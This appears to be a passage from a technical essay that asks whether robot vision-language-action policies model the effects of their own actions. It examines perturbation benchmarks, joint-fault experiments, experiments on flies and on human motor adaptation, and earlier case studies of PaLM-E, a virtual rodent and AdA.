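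If these old actions caused the failures, observing more often should prevent them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four policies, varying the number of actions between observations from 2 to 16. In all 18 settings, a change still lowered success by 11.1 to 23.0 points. Some policies did worse when they observed more often. After a change, X-VLA succeeded in 39.2% of runs when it observed the scene every 16 actions, but in only 10.8% when it observed every two. The shorter interval also meant that X-VLA predicted fewer actions at once, so the frequency of observation may not be the only reason for the difference.

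A policy might also fail because it cannot handle the changed scene at all, even when nothing interrupts it. Zhang and colleagues tested this for camera shifts by adding runs in which the camera started in its new position. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original camera position, 12.4% when the camera shifted mid-task, and 1.3% when it started in the new position. The rates for π0.5 were 79.5%, 55.3% and 51.3%.

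Most of the loss therefore came from the new viewpoint, though a policy did somewhat better if it had already made progress from the old one. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with the original camera and with the mid-task shift but failed when it had the new view from the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object.

The interruption may still matter in some cases. In 84 cases across three policies, the robot succeeded from either viewpoint but failed when the camera shifted partway through. In 13 of these, it had no old actions left to execute. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since each policy attempted each case only once per condition.

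A camera shift is an ambiguous test of AE-2. The arm moves as before, but its movements look different in the image, so the relation between the policy's outputs and its inputs has changed. A policy that had modeled this relation only for the old viewpoint would fail, but so would a reactive policy that could not locate objects from the new one. X-VLA's failures are consistent with either explanation.

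*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) extended the comparison to moved objects and pushes on the arm. Ten policies carried out chains of five instructions in simulation. Each case compared three runs that shared the same history up to one of the instructions: one with no change, one with the change in place when that instruction began, and one in which the change came during the movement.

Changes to what the robot sees, such as image noise, lowered success by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-movement. For changes to the objects or the robot itself, timing made no detectable difference. Success was an estimated 0.6 points lower when the change arrived mid-movement, with an uncertainty range from 2.2 points lower to 0.9 points higher. A push on the arm lowered success by 5.6 points on average in the runs where it occurred, and its timing also had no detectable effect.

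If a policy had committed to a plan for the block's old position, moving the block mid-reach should hurt performance more than placing it in the new position from the start. The lack of a clear difference suggests that these policies respond to a moved block much as they would to any other starting position. Both reactive correction and predictive correction that replans after each observation would produce this result.

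A policy could complete the interrupted instruction without having adapted to the change. Even when a policy completed that instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one in the changed scene. The policies' memory resets at each new instruction, so they could not carry over anything they had learned about the change.

### Policies that replay trained motions

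Some policies fail because they move toward where an object was during training. LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks used in much of this work, provides 50 demonstrations of each task in nearly the same layout, so a policy can do well while making little use of object positions. In 2025 Xueyang Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO, which tests for this by swapping the positions of objects before a run.

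*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) collects the published LIBERO-PRO scores. When objects exchanged positions, the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and NORA had a success rate of zero in all four groups of tasks, and π0.5 averaged 21%. The four policies averaged between 78% and 96% when only the appearance of objects or the wording of the instruction changed. Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the models had learned to replay trajectories.

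Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, found a similar problem, which they call the "memory trap", on a real robot arm. Over four tasks, π0 succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with objects in familiar positions, but in only 34 of 80 when the experimenters shifted them by 5 to 15 cm. On one task, moving the object 15 cm along one axis reduced π0's successes from 17 of 20 to one. Xu and colleagues describe the arm as heading for the object's original location. Their automatic detector reports a memory trap whenever the gripper has almost stopped while still far from the target, so a robot stuck for another reason would also trigger it.

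Singh and Kanjilal also tested π0.5 with the target object displaced by increasing distances along one axis. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. A robot that only replayed a fixed path would almost always miss an object displaced by 14 cm, so π0.5 must have been adjusting to the object's position, though only within a limited range.

The failures in CALVIN-MAX also look different. The gripper turned toward the target's new position within a few steps of the move, in failed runs as well as successful ones. Only 27 of 150 failures passed through the old position. In most of the others, the policy had apparently detected the move and failed later. Training may explain the difference, because in CALVIN each instruction starts from wherever the last one left the robot and the objects, while LIBERO's demonstrations hardly vary the layout.

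### A policy that acts on what it perceives

Singh and Kanjilal built a policy that should not be able to rely on replay. They generated about 130,000 training runs in which almost every object was in a new place. A separate perception system gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions. The policy also receives summaries of the wrist camera's view and of the whole scene, along with the instruction.

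They then gave each object on the policy's list the position of another object but left the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts, where a replayed motion would work best, and from 96.5% to 3% in exchanged layouts.

Success rates alone do not show that the robot reached for the false positions, since a list that contradicts the images might have confused it. A second test, in which Singh and Kanjilal removed the list, reduces this concern. The policy still succeeded in 96.5% of runs in the original layouts and 69% in the exchanged ones. It did much worse with a false list than with none, so it was using the list to choose its actions.

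This is better evidence about the cause of the robot's behavior than a recovery rate, because the experimenters changed one input and left the scene alone. But it is evidence only that the robot is sensitive to the present scene. The reactive gripper on its rail and the predictive one would both go to the wrong place if given a false distance.

### What follows from success and from failure

A policy that fails to recover may still model the effects of its own actions. It could predict its hand's motion accurately but move the hand toward a remembered location. It could also fail because of poor perception. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned up noisy images before passing them to X-VLA, its success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% without any change to the policy.

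Policies sometimes fail because of flaws in the test. At the largest displacement along one axis in LIBERO-PRO, the object is out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. When LIBERO-PRO changes the task, the usual evaluation code gives the policy the old instruction but checks for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation in which giving π0.5 the correct instruction raised its score from 4% to 26%.

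The memory-trap results show that some policies largely ignore where things are, so recovering from a scene perturbation is a real achievement. But recovery is expected under both kinds of correction, so a high recovery rate gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that task success in their own results does not directly establish that a policy detected the change internally or deliberately replanned.

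### The same observation from two causes

A sharper test would bring the robot to the same observation in two ways. In one run, the robot pushes the block to a certain spot. In the other, a person moves the block there, and the arm ends up in the same pose as in the first run. The experimenter then compares the robot's next actions. Only the history differs, so any systematic difference in the actions must come from what the policy retains of that history.

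Suppose the gripper starts two runs 8 cm from its goal, and its next reading is 4.6 cm in both. In the first run, its controller commanded a move of 3.4 cm. In the second, as in the earlier example, the controller commanded 6.4 cm and someone pushed the gripper back 3 cm. The table gives the next command from four controllers that all aim to remove four fifths of the error.

| Controller | After its own move | After an outside push |
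|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Predictive, relies fully on the new reading | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Predictive, averages its prediction and the reading | 3.68 | 2.48 |
| Predictive, revises its estimate of $b$ | 3.68 | 6.93 |

In the second run, the third controller averages the expected 1.6 and the actual 4.6 to get an estimate of 3.1, so it issues a smaller command. The fourth controller roughly halves its estimate of how much effect its commands have, so it issues a larger one.

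Identical actions would show only that the policy does not use the cause of the change at that moment. The policy could still have a forward model, because the second controller has one and behaves just like the reactive controller. The test is unnecessary for a policy that receives only the present observation, such as RageVLA, because its actions must have the same distribution in both cases.

Different actions would be more informative, but only if they differed in the way a forward model predicts. Two of the predictive controllers change their commands in opposite directions, so the experimenter would have to specify the expected difference in advance. That difference should also grow with the size of the push and disappear when there is no push.

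The most serious confound is that the policy may have seen the push. If its stored images include a person's hand, it could slow down because it learned from demonstrations to do so near hands, without predicting anything about its own actions. To rule this out, whatever applies the force would have to be invisible to the policy. Even then, a block that slides without the gripper touching it looks unusual, and the policy might respond to that alone. If the policy also keeps a record of past commands, a test could control for this by changing only that record and keeping the stored images the same. The arm's speed, any actions still waiting in a chunk, and the random numbers the policy uses to generate actions would also have to be the same in both conditions.

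No published study appears to have run this test on a robot policy. The closest is *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, by Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026). In one of their tasks, a robot picks up a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the current input doesn't show where the block came from. They gave a policy called Mem-0 each of the two possible memories, with the same current input and the same random numbers, and compared the actions.

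The action changed in all 64 pairs, but the policy chose the correct tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly with both memories and every set of random numbers in only 20 pairs. In a second task, swapping two blocks, the two memories produced different actions in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray with either memory. A changed action therefore does not show that the policy used its memory to make the right choice.

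Their controls would also be useful in the sharper test. They compared histories that differed only in irrelevant detours and confirmed that the detours had little effect on the choice. They also found that looking only at the next action can miss an effect. In one experiment, the first actions after a change of memory favored neither target, but every run later went to the target that matched the memory. On a real two-armed robot, changing the random numbers altered the actions about nine times as much as changing the memory did, so an experimenter who did not control the random numbers could easily miss the effect of the history.

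Zhang, Xiang and Chen varied what the robot had to remember about its task, but they did not compare the robot's own action with an outside push that led to the same scene. That comparison would be fairly easy in a simulator, which can move a block without showing a hand and can repeat a run almost exactly. When Pakdamansavoji replayed 293 runs without changing anything, 283 matched the original in every detail.

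## What happens when the robot's own actions change their effects

When someone moves a block, the pushes that a robot learned from demonstrations still work from the new position. An action-effect perturbation instead changes what the robot's commands do, for example by locking a joint, delaying the commands or reversing an axis of movement. The robot can then respond as usual to a familiar observation, but the response no longer has the effect that made it right. These perturbations are therefore a better test of whether a policy models the effects of its actions, although a reactive controller can cope with some of them.

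### Reversing the gripper

Suppose someone swaps the wires on the gripper's motor, so that $b$ changes from 1 to −1 and every command moves the gripper the wrong way. If the gripper is 8 cm from its goal, the reactive rule $u = 0.8e$ still commands 6.4, and the error grows to 14.4 cm. On the next step it grows to 25.9 cm, because each correction multiplies the error by 1.8.

A controller with a fixed forward model fails in the same way. Its model has $\hat b = 1$ and predicts that a command of 6.4 will leave 1.6 cm. The next reading is 14.4, 12.8 cm off the prediction, but the controller can't revise $\hat b$, so it has to treat the difference as an outside push. It then commands 11.52, as the reactive controller does. It still runs off the end of the rail, even though it chooses between commands by predicting their effects and so satisfies even the strict reading of AE-2.

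Now suppose the controller re-estimates $b$ from its last command and the result:

$$\hat b = \frac{e_t - e_{t+1}}{u_t} = \frac{8 - 14.4}{6.4} = -1.$$

With this estimate, the command that should leave a fifth of the error is −11.52. It leaves 2.88 cm, and the next command leaves 0.58 cm, so the controller has recovered after one bad step.

Quick adaptation is thus evidence that a controller has detected the new effects of its commands. Failure to adapt is much weaker evidence that a controller doesn't model the effects of its commands, since one with a fixed model also fails to adapt.

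The perturbation also has to be large enough to make the old response wrong. The reactive rule works for any $b$ between 0 and 2.5, so an assessor who halved the motor's strength and saw the gripper recover would have learned little.

### Flies with reversed vision

Biologists reversed the effects of animals' movements long before anyone tried it on robot policies. In the classic case, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, used a hoverfly to study how animals distinguish changes they cause from outside changes. If a striped drum turns around the fly, the fly turns with it. But when the fly turns by itself, the stripes also sweep across its eyes, and it doesn't turn back. It may ignore what it sees during its own turns, or its brain may use an efference copy to cancel the motion it expects.

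The experimenters twisted the fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction the stripes moved across its eyes. The fly then turned round and round without stopping. If it had ignored its vision while turning, it should have turned normally.

This ruled out temporary blindness, but it did not establish an efference copy. According to *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1988), Mittelstaedt noted in 1951 that the fly could escape its own stabilizing reflex in other ways. A plain feedback loop with added spontaneous turns would also run away if someone reversed the feedback. The gripper's two failing controllers show the same ambiguity.

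Later experiments tested whether flies could adapt. Heisenberg and Wolf glued fruit flies to a device that measured how hard each fly tried to turn, and rotated the surrounding scene as if the fly were really turning. When they reversed this coupling, the scene usually began to spin out of control as soon as it had moved by 0.1 degrees, the smallest step its motor could make. *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila* reviews an earlier experiment in which Heisenberg and Wolf reversed the coupling for a single black stripe, which flies normally prefer to keep in front of them. The flies first drove the stripe behind them, but within 45 minutes every fly could hold it in front.

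That looks like slow re-estimation of $b$, but mutant flies without most of the brain's visual lobes suggest a simpler explanation. These flies cannot tell which way a scene is moving, yet they stabilize it whether the coupling is normal or reversed. Heisenberg and colleagues propose that the fly continues any behavior that reduces the deviation from the desired state and abandons any that increases it. The fly doesn't need to predict what a behavior will do to follow this rule.

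A gripper could use a similar rule. At each step it moves by 0.8 times its distance from the goal, keeps its direction if the last step reduced the error, and switches direction if the error grew. The table shows its error in centimeters after a plain reversal and after a reversal that also halves the motor's strength.

| Controller | $b$ | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
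| Reactive, or fixed forward model | −1 | 8.00 | 14.40 | 25.92 | 46.66 |
| Re-estimates $b$ | −1 | 8.00 | 14.40 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| Switches direction | −1 | 8.00 | 14.40 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| Re-estimates $b$ | −0.5 | 8.00 | 11.20 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Switches direction | −0.5 | 8.00 | 11.20 | 6.72 | 4.03 |

When a perturbation only reverses an action's effect, a controller that switches direction does exactly as well as one that re-estimates $b$. If the strength of the effect changes too, only the controller that re-estimates $b$ issues a command of the right size. A robot experiment should therefore change both the direction and the strength of an action's effects and record the size of the first good correction.

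### Force fields and after-effects

In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published an experiment that became a standard test of human adaptation. Participants held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets while the robot's motors pushed on their hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. Their first reaches bent off course, but with practice the paths became nearly straight again. When the experimenters turned the force off without warning, the paths bent the opposite way. This after-effect showed that participants had learned to issue commands that allowed for the push in advance, rather than merely stiffening their arms.

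People can also correct a reach in their first trial with a new force, as *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* points out. A robot that reached its target despite such a force might only be reacting to its drift. A change in how the movement starts, before any feedback about the drift arrives, would be better evidence of learning.

After-effects don't require a forward model either. In the earlier example of a spring pulling on the gripper, a stored quantity grew to 1.6 and canceled the pull. If the spring snapped, that quantity would drive the gripper 1.6 cm past its goal. This would be an after-effect, even though the controller doesn't model $b$. The force in Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's experiment changed with the participant's own movement, so a single constant could not cancel it. But a controller that learned which extra push to add to each intended movement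 could cancel the force, and would also produce after-effects.

The detailed shape of the movements is more informative. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999) compared people's reaches in a new force field with those of simulated controllers. A controller with only a forward model did not match the human data, but one that combined an adaptive forward model with an adaptive inverse model did, including a complex pattern of almost abrupt changes in the hand's path. This makes a forward model more plausible, but only relative to the controllers they simulated.

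### Balancing a pole without seeing it

Another way to test for prediction is to remove the observation. In *Forward models in visuomotor control*, Mehta and Schaal (2002) studied people balancing a pole, which is hard because the pole is unstable and vision is slow. When they hid the pole for up to 550 milliseconds, people's actions were indistinguishable from those with full vision.

Mehta and Schaal compared several control schemes, some with a forward model and some without, and their experiments excluded most of them. The data supported a forward model that processes sensory information before it reaches the controller, as in the network by Friedrich and colleagues. The pole's next position depends on how the hand moves, so an extrapolation that left out the person's own commands would soon become inaccurate.

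The same test is less informative when a robot can finish its task from memory. In *Enabling Stateful Behaviors for Diffusion-based Policy Learning*, Liu, Weigend and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to scoop a rubber duck out of a tank of water. Their policy received the action sequence it had previously generated, and it succeeded in 80% of trials with the camera's view blocked. Diffusion Policy, which did not receive its past actions, succeeded in 50%.

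The component Liu and colleagues added learned how one sequence of actions leads to the next, not what the camera would show after a given action. Once a scoop has begun well, the robot can continue it in much the same way each time, but a person balancing a pole would drop it if they replayed earlier hand movements. Hiding the scene is a good test for a forward model only if replaying earlier movements would fail at the task.

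### Adaptation that increases the error

Researchers have usually explained human adaptation as the brain updating a forward model and then planning with it. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) proposed in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* that errors may instead adjust the learned policy directly.

Suppose the gripper uses direct adjustment. It makes one movement per trial from the same starting point, using a stored command, and adds a fifth of each miss to that command. With $b = 1$, a miss of 1 cm shrinks to 0.8 cm and then 0.64 cm. With $b = -1$, it grows to 1.2 cm and then 1.44 cm. This controller can adapt to ordinary disturbances without predicting anything, because its update rule works when $b$ is positive, as it usually is. A controller that learned from its prediction errors that $b$ was negative, and then planned with that estimate, would reduce the miss even after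 the reversal.

Direct policy learning and learning through a forward model predict very similar behavior in ordinary adaptation experiments. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore gave 47 participants mirror-reversed visual feedback across three experiments. Implicit adaptation, the part that does not depend on a deliberate strategy, increased the participants' errors. Its time course and its pattern across targets fitted direct policy learning but not learning through a forward model. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, a related study, isolated implicit adaptation from strategy and again found that it went in the wrong direction. Three days of training weakened this adaptation only moderately.

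These results are consistent with people having forward models. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept that there is clear evidence that people have them and use them to track the state of the body, which counts as a use in perception or control. They dispute that these models produce the trial-by-trial adjustment of movements. So even in a system that has a forward model, adaptation may come from something else.

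People can eventually learn to correct in the right direction. Abdelghani and Tweed (2010), in *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, asked five people to steer a cursor with a reversed joystick toward a target that jumped during each movement. The "sensitivity derivatives", which are how much the error changes with each command, correspond to $b$. At first the participants tended to set off and correct in the wrong direction. After about 3,000 reversed trials, their movements resembled normal ones, although two participants never worked out how the joystick controlled the cursor.

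Abdelghani and Tweed interpret this as the brain revising its estimate of what its commands do. But 3,000 trials is also enough time to learn new responses without any such estimate. An earlier study by Gritsenko and Kalaska, which they discuss, tests this better. Participants practiced reaching for stationary targets under mirror reversal. When a target then jumped, their first corrections often went the wrong way. If all their commands had relied on one revised estimate, practice on stationary targets should have fixed the corrections too.

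Abdelghani and Tweed reply that there could be a single estimate that depends on context. That is possible, but the more an estimate varies with context, the harder it is to distinguish from separate responses learned for each situation. Researchers could give the same test to a robot that had adapted to a reversed axis in one task, by requiring it to correct for a different disturbance without further practice.

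Most deployed robot policies have fixed weights, so a miss cannot change the policy the way it changes the gripper's stored command. If such a policy adapts during a run, the change must come through its inputs or its memory. This rules out one rival explanation, but not the direction-switching rule, which needs only a little memory.

### Robot arms with faulty joints

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of VLAs in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. They simulated faults in a seven-jointed arm, one joint at a time, with 2,000 runs of LIBERO tasks for each fault. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs with a healthy arm and an average of 48.4% with one joint locked.

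That average combines very different faults. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent when each joint is locked and when it has 300 times its normal friction. The last column gives the results with a calibrator that Jo and colleagues built to compensate for faults.

| Joint | Locked | Friction × 300 | Locked, with calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
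| 2 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Average | 48.4 | 55.1 | 55.2 |

Locking joint 1 or joint 3 often makes a task nearly impossible for any controller, so failures in those cases are almost no evidence about the policy. Excluding those two joints, the average success rate with a locked joint is about 67%.

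Adding friction was meant to avoid this problem, because it leaves every position of the arm within reach. π0.5 still averaged only 61.4% with 150 times the normal friction, 57.7% with 200 times and 55.1% with 300 times. Jo and colleagues conclude that physical impossibility cannot explain all of the loss. They are probably right, but the friction results are less independent of the locked-joint results than they appear. For six of the seven joints, the success rate at the highest friction was within seven points of the rate with that joint locked. Some of these joints may hardly have moved, which would have made the tasks nearly as hard as with a locked joint, even if they were feasible in principle.

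There is also a simpler reason π0.5 could not adapt as the re-estimating gripper did. In this study, it chose each chunk of eight actions using only the current observation and the instruction. It received no record of its past commands or their results, so it could not tell that a joint had stopped responding. It could react to where the arm had ended up, which was often enough when joint 4 or joint 5 failed. The low scores therefore do not show whether π0.5 has a fixed model of a healthy arm.

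Even correct information about the fault does not guarantee success. Jo and colleagues tested a standard method that was given the identity of the locked joint and used the remaining joints to bring the hand as close as possible to where π0.5 commanded it to go. It averaged 46.8%, slightly worse than π0.5 without help. They suggest that small leftover errors and unusual arm postures gradually took the robot away from the situations the policy was trained on.

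### Releasing the joint

Jo and colleagues also separated the effects of the fault itself from those of the situations it leads to. They ran the robot with a locked joint for a set number of steps, then released the joint and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed its task.

After the release, the robot's commands had their normal effects again, so an outdated model of those effects could no longer explain the failures. The remaining failures came from where the fault had left the arm and the objects. Part of the damage from an action-effect perturbation is thus the same kind that a scene perturbation does, and an assessor has to separate that part from the rest to learn how a policy copes with changed effects.

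The harm such drift does seems to depend on its kind. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added errors to the commands of another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, for two seconds and then stopped. They matched the size of these errors to those caused by an attack on the robot's camera images. The policy succeeded in 89.9% of episodes when the errors kept changing direction and 87.0% when they kept the same direction, but in 36.2% after the attack itself. So the policy could often recover from two seconds of wrong movement, depending on the movements. Jo and colleagues likewise found that random command errors lead the arm into different states from those a locked joint produces. A policy that is robust to noisy commands may therefore still fail when a joint locks.

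These losses don't show that changed effects are harder to handle than moved objects, even though π0.5 lost 48 points on average with a locked joint and about 35 when its target moved in LIBERO-MAX. The joint stayed locked for the whole run, while the object moved only once. The two studies also started from different success rates, and there is no common scale for comparing centimeters of displacement with a locked wrist. Leaving out just joints 1 and 3 would reduce the average loss from a locked joint to about 30 points, which is less than the loss from a moved target.

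### Inferring the fault from recent movement

Jo and colleagues' calibrator, J-PARC, works alongside π0.5 without changing its weights. One network reads how far each joint moved over the last six steps and produces a code for the likely fault. The researchers trained this network to detect whether a joint was faulty and, if so, which one. A second network receives the code, the planned actions, the current state of the arm and a short history of commands and states. It then adjusts where the hand should move, without changing the hand's rotation or the gripper.

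To train the second network, the researchers paired each locked-joint run with a healthy run from the same start. If the hand strayed more than 2 cm from the healthy path, the training target was a movement back toward it. Otherwise, the target was no correction.

The calibrator raised the average success rate with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2% without reducing performance with a healthy arm. When a real robot had to place a bowl with joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial without the calibrator and succeeded in most trials with it.

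Only part of the improvement came from identifying the fault. On the five joints whose faults were usually survivable, π0.5 averaged 66.7%. A calibrator with neither the fault code nor the history reached 71.1%, a gain that must have come from learning to react better to the current state. Adding the code raised the average to 72.3%, and adding the history raised it to 76.2%. About half of the total gain therefore depended on information about the recent past.

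The fault code is limited because the network that produces it receives joint movements but not commands. A joint that stays still may be stuck, or it may not have been told to move. Only the second network has both the commands and the results, so only it could learn how they are related.

### Policies trained to use their history

J-PARC adds adaptation to a policy that lacks it. Other researchers have trained policies from the start on robot bodies and environments whose physics keeps changing, so that no fixed response works in all of them.

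In the best-known early case, from 2019, OpenAI trained a network with memory to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a humanlike robot hand. It trained the network entirely in simulation, constantly varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube, and then kept the weights fixed. In simulated tests, the researchers erased the network's memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint partway through a run. The hand slowed down and then gradually regained speed. Since only the memory could change, the network must have been using its recent experience to improve, though the speed alone does not show what the memory contained.

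Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a four-legged robot, makes the hidden information more explicit. In simulation, a walking policy first receives a short code computed from the true friction, load, motor strength and similar properties. These values aren't available on a real robot, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the code from about half a second of past states and actions. If the robot steps onto a slippery surface, the same commands move its legs differently than they would on firm ground. This changes the estimated code, which changes how the walking policy responds.

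In 2025, researchers at the robotics company Skild AI extended this approach with LocoFormer, a locomotion policy trained on many computer-generated bodies. Its memory is much longer and lasts from one attempt to the next. It can control legged and wheeled robots it never encountered in training, cope with motor failures, and do better after earlier falls. J-PARC (2026) applies the idea of inferring a hidden condition to a VLA-controlled arm, though with far less varied training.

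Unlike the reactive gripper, these systems can respond differently to the same current observation depending on what effects their commands have recently had. Their training makes this less surprising, because a policy that has practiced on thousands of altered bodies may have learned a response to each pattern of recent history, much as a cloned policy learns recoveries from demonstrated corrections.

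### Whether inferring a hidden parameter is modeling

The re-estimating gripper is the clearest case in which inferring a parameter counts as modeling. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, it has a state, $\hat b$, that estimates the contingency AE-2 concerns, changes when that contingency changes, and determines the next command.

One could object that the gripper can compute its command as $u = 0.8e/\hat b$ without predicting the result. Rapid Motor Adaptation also chooses actions without predicting their results, since its policy takes a state and a code and outputs an action. If AE-2 requires the system to compute the expected result of a candidate command, neither qualifies.

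This seems too strict for the gripper. Anyone who knows $\hat b$ can work out the effect of every possible command, so the estimate contains action-conditioned predictions even if the controller does not compute them explicitly. The controller's commands are also correct because the estimate is correct. The objection is stronger against a learned code. A code for "joint 2 has locked" might work like $\hat b$, or it might only select a set of responses that worked in that condition during training. The direction-switching gripper is close to this second possibility, since its stored direction tracks only the sign of $b$.

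The two possibilities differ in how far the code can be reused. With $\hat b = -0.5$, the gripper can halve its error, remove four fifths of it or move away from the goal, all without new learning. A code that only selects practiced responses should fail when the goal or the size of the change is new. J-PARC provides a little evidence of reuse, since it was trained only on locked joints and still raised success under high friction from 55.1% to 59.2%. But friction that strong affected most joints much as a lock did, so the test condition was similar to the training condition.

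LocoFormer's success with unfamiliar bodies is better evidence, because its designers could not have supplied a practiced response for each one. But every body had the same broad task of moving around. A more demanding test would let a robot discover during one task that a joint is reversed and weakened, then give it a different task in which the right command depends on both the joint's direction and its strength. A correct first command in the new task would show that the robot had carried over something about what its commands do.

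## What architecture, training and internal probes show

Developers usually publish a policy's inputs and what they trained it to predict, so an assessor can consider these as well as its behavior. Anyone with the weights can also examine what the policy's activations encode and which of them its actions depend on. The inputs are often enough to rule out some uses of a forward model, but showing that a policy has one and uses it requires experiments on the network itself.

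### What a policy's inputs rule out

In the earlier case, the gripper ended up 4.6 cm from its goal instead of the expected 1.6 cm. To detect the discrepancy, the controller needs the new reading and either the expected one or the previous reading and command, from which it can work out what to expect. A network that receives only the present observation and keeps no memory has only the 4.6 cm reading, so it can't compare the actual result with an expected one. It therefore can't distinguish its own movement from a shove by predicting the movement's effects, and it can't revise an estimate of what its commands do.

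Such a network could still have a forward model. Within a single pass, it could predict that a command of 3.68 would leave 0.92 cm, and choose the command for that reason. Many policies start from a random action chunk and refine it over several steps, and a prediction of what the provisional chunk would do could guide that refinement.

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes standard VLAs as predicting actions mainly from the current observation. OpenVLA receives no past steps, and π0.5 normally receives current camera images, the robot's state and an instruction. But the state can contain information about past steps. If it included the last target sent to the motors as well as the arm's actual position, even a policy without memory could detect a stuck joint.

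Other policies, including π0.7 and the policy in *PLaW-VLA* (2026), receive past frames. These show how the block and the arm have moved, but not what the policy commanded. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input could in principle recompute its old command from an old frame. But most current policies choose actions partly at random, so they could work out only which commands were likely.

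A policy that receives past actions as well as past frames has all the information it needs for the comparison, but it may not make it. The duck-scooping policy in the previous section, for example, used its past actions to continue a familiar motion.

Some robots also give the policy the rest of the last action chunk. In real-time chunking, which Kevin Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the policy computes a new one. The method fixes the start of the new chunk to the actions the robot will execute during that computation, then generates the rest to fit them. Those actions are pending commands, like the ones the delayed gripper subtracted from its old reading, so a policy could use them to predict where the arm will be when the new actions begin. They don't show whether earlier actions worked, because their own results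 haven't arrived yet. The policy could also use them only to join the two chunks smoothly, which doesn't require predicting their effects.

### Three case studies from 2023

Butlin and colleagues applied AE-2 to three systems, reasoning mostly from inputs and training. One was PaLM-E, a Google language model that takes images as well as text and writes plans for a robot. A separate policy unit, trained to imitate people steering a robot, turns each step of the plan into movements. Butlin and colleagues found it hard to see how the complete system could have learned what its outputs do, because its developers trained the parts separately and the system never encountered the effects of its own outputs during training. Little in the training environments changed on its own, so the system also had no need to distinguish the changes it caused from other changes.

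Butlin and colleagues thought the best case for embodiment lay in the policy unit, because its input includes some past observations. Suppose the instruction is to push a block east, and the block drifts north as the arm moves. The policy unit could detect that the new observations differ from those it predicted from the earlier ones, and correct its push. Butlin and colleagues objected that it would be comparing past and present observations without taking account of its own actions in between. It learns which outputs to produce for a given sequence of observations, but not how those outputs affect what it observes next. They did not rule out that the policy unit is embodied.

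The drifting block is weak evidence for a model even without this objection, since a policy that received only the latest image could push the block back whenever it was too far north. The history would matter more if the block kept drifting because one side dragged on the table. A policy that related the drift to its own pushes could then move its point of contact and prevent the next drift, while one that responded only to the latest image would keep correcting the same error.

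The second system, a "virtual rodent" from 2019, is a simulated body with 38 degrees of freedom. Its developers used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to control the body. Butlin and colleagues thought this architecture could plausibly learn and use a model of the body, but were unsure whether the tasks required one. Nothing in the rodent's world changed except through its own actions. It could apparently succeed by combining stereotyped movements such as running, jumping and rearing, so a fairly simple mapping from inputs to outputs might have been enough.

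DeepMind's AdA (2023) controls a simpler virtual body and receives several hundred steps of past observations, actions and rewards. Its developers trained it on a very wide range of tasks, and it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. They also trained it to predict future actions, rewards and values (estimates of total future reward). Because AdA makes predictions from interleaved inputs and outputs, Butlin and colleagues judged it perhaps the most likely of the three to be embodied. But they questioned whether it would learn to model itself, because its tasks emphasize finding strategies more than coordinating a complex body.

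AdA's predictions only partly match AE-2. AdA receives rewards as inputs, and they depend on its actions, so predicting them is a kind of output-input modeling. But a network can predict that a reward is near without predicting how turning will shift the image.

Butlin and colleagues concede that architecture, training and behavior may not be enough to determine whether a system models the effects of its own actions. An assessor may know that a recurrent network learned to control a virtual body through reinforcement learning, and still not know whether its success relies on a learned model of how its outputs affect its inputs. Finding out would require examining the information in the network's hidden layers.

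### Policies that learn from their own attempts

Developers now train some robot policies partly by reinforcement learning on the policies' own attempts. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 learned from autonomous runs as well as from human corrections. A separate network estimated how close each situation was to success, and labels in the training data showed which actions had improved on that estimate.

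One of the objections to PaLM-E doesn't apply here, because such a policy encounters the consequences of its own outputs in training. Homes and workplaces also change more than the rodent's static world did. But reinforcement learning mainly strengthens the case for AE-1, the agency indicator, since Butlin and colleagues consider it arguably sufficient for agency. On AE-2, the policy is in roughly the same position as the rodent.

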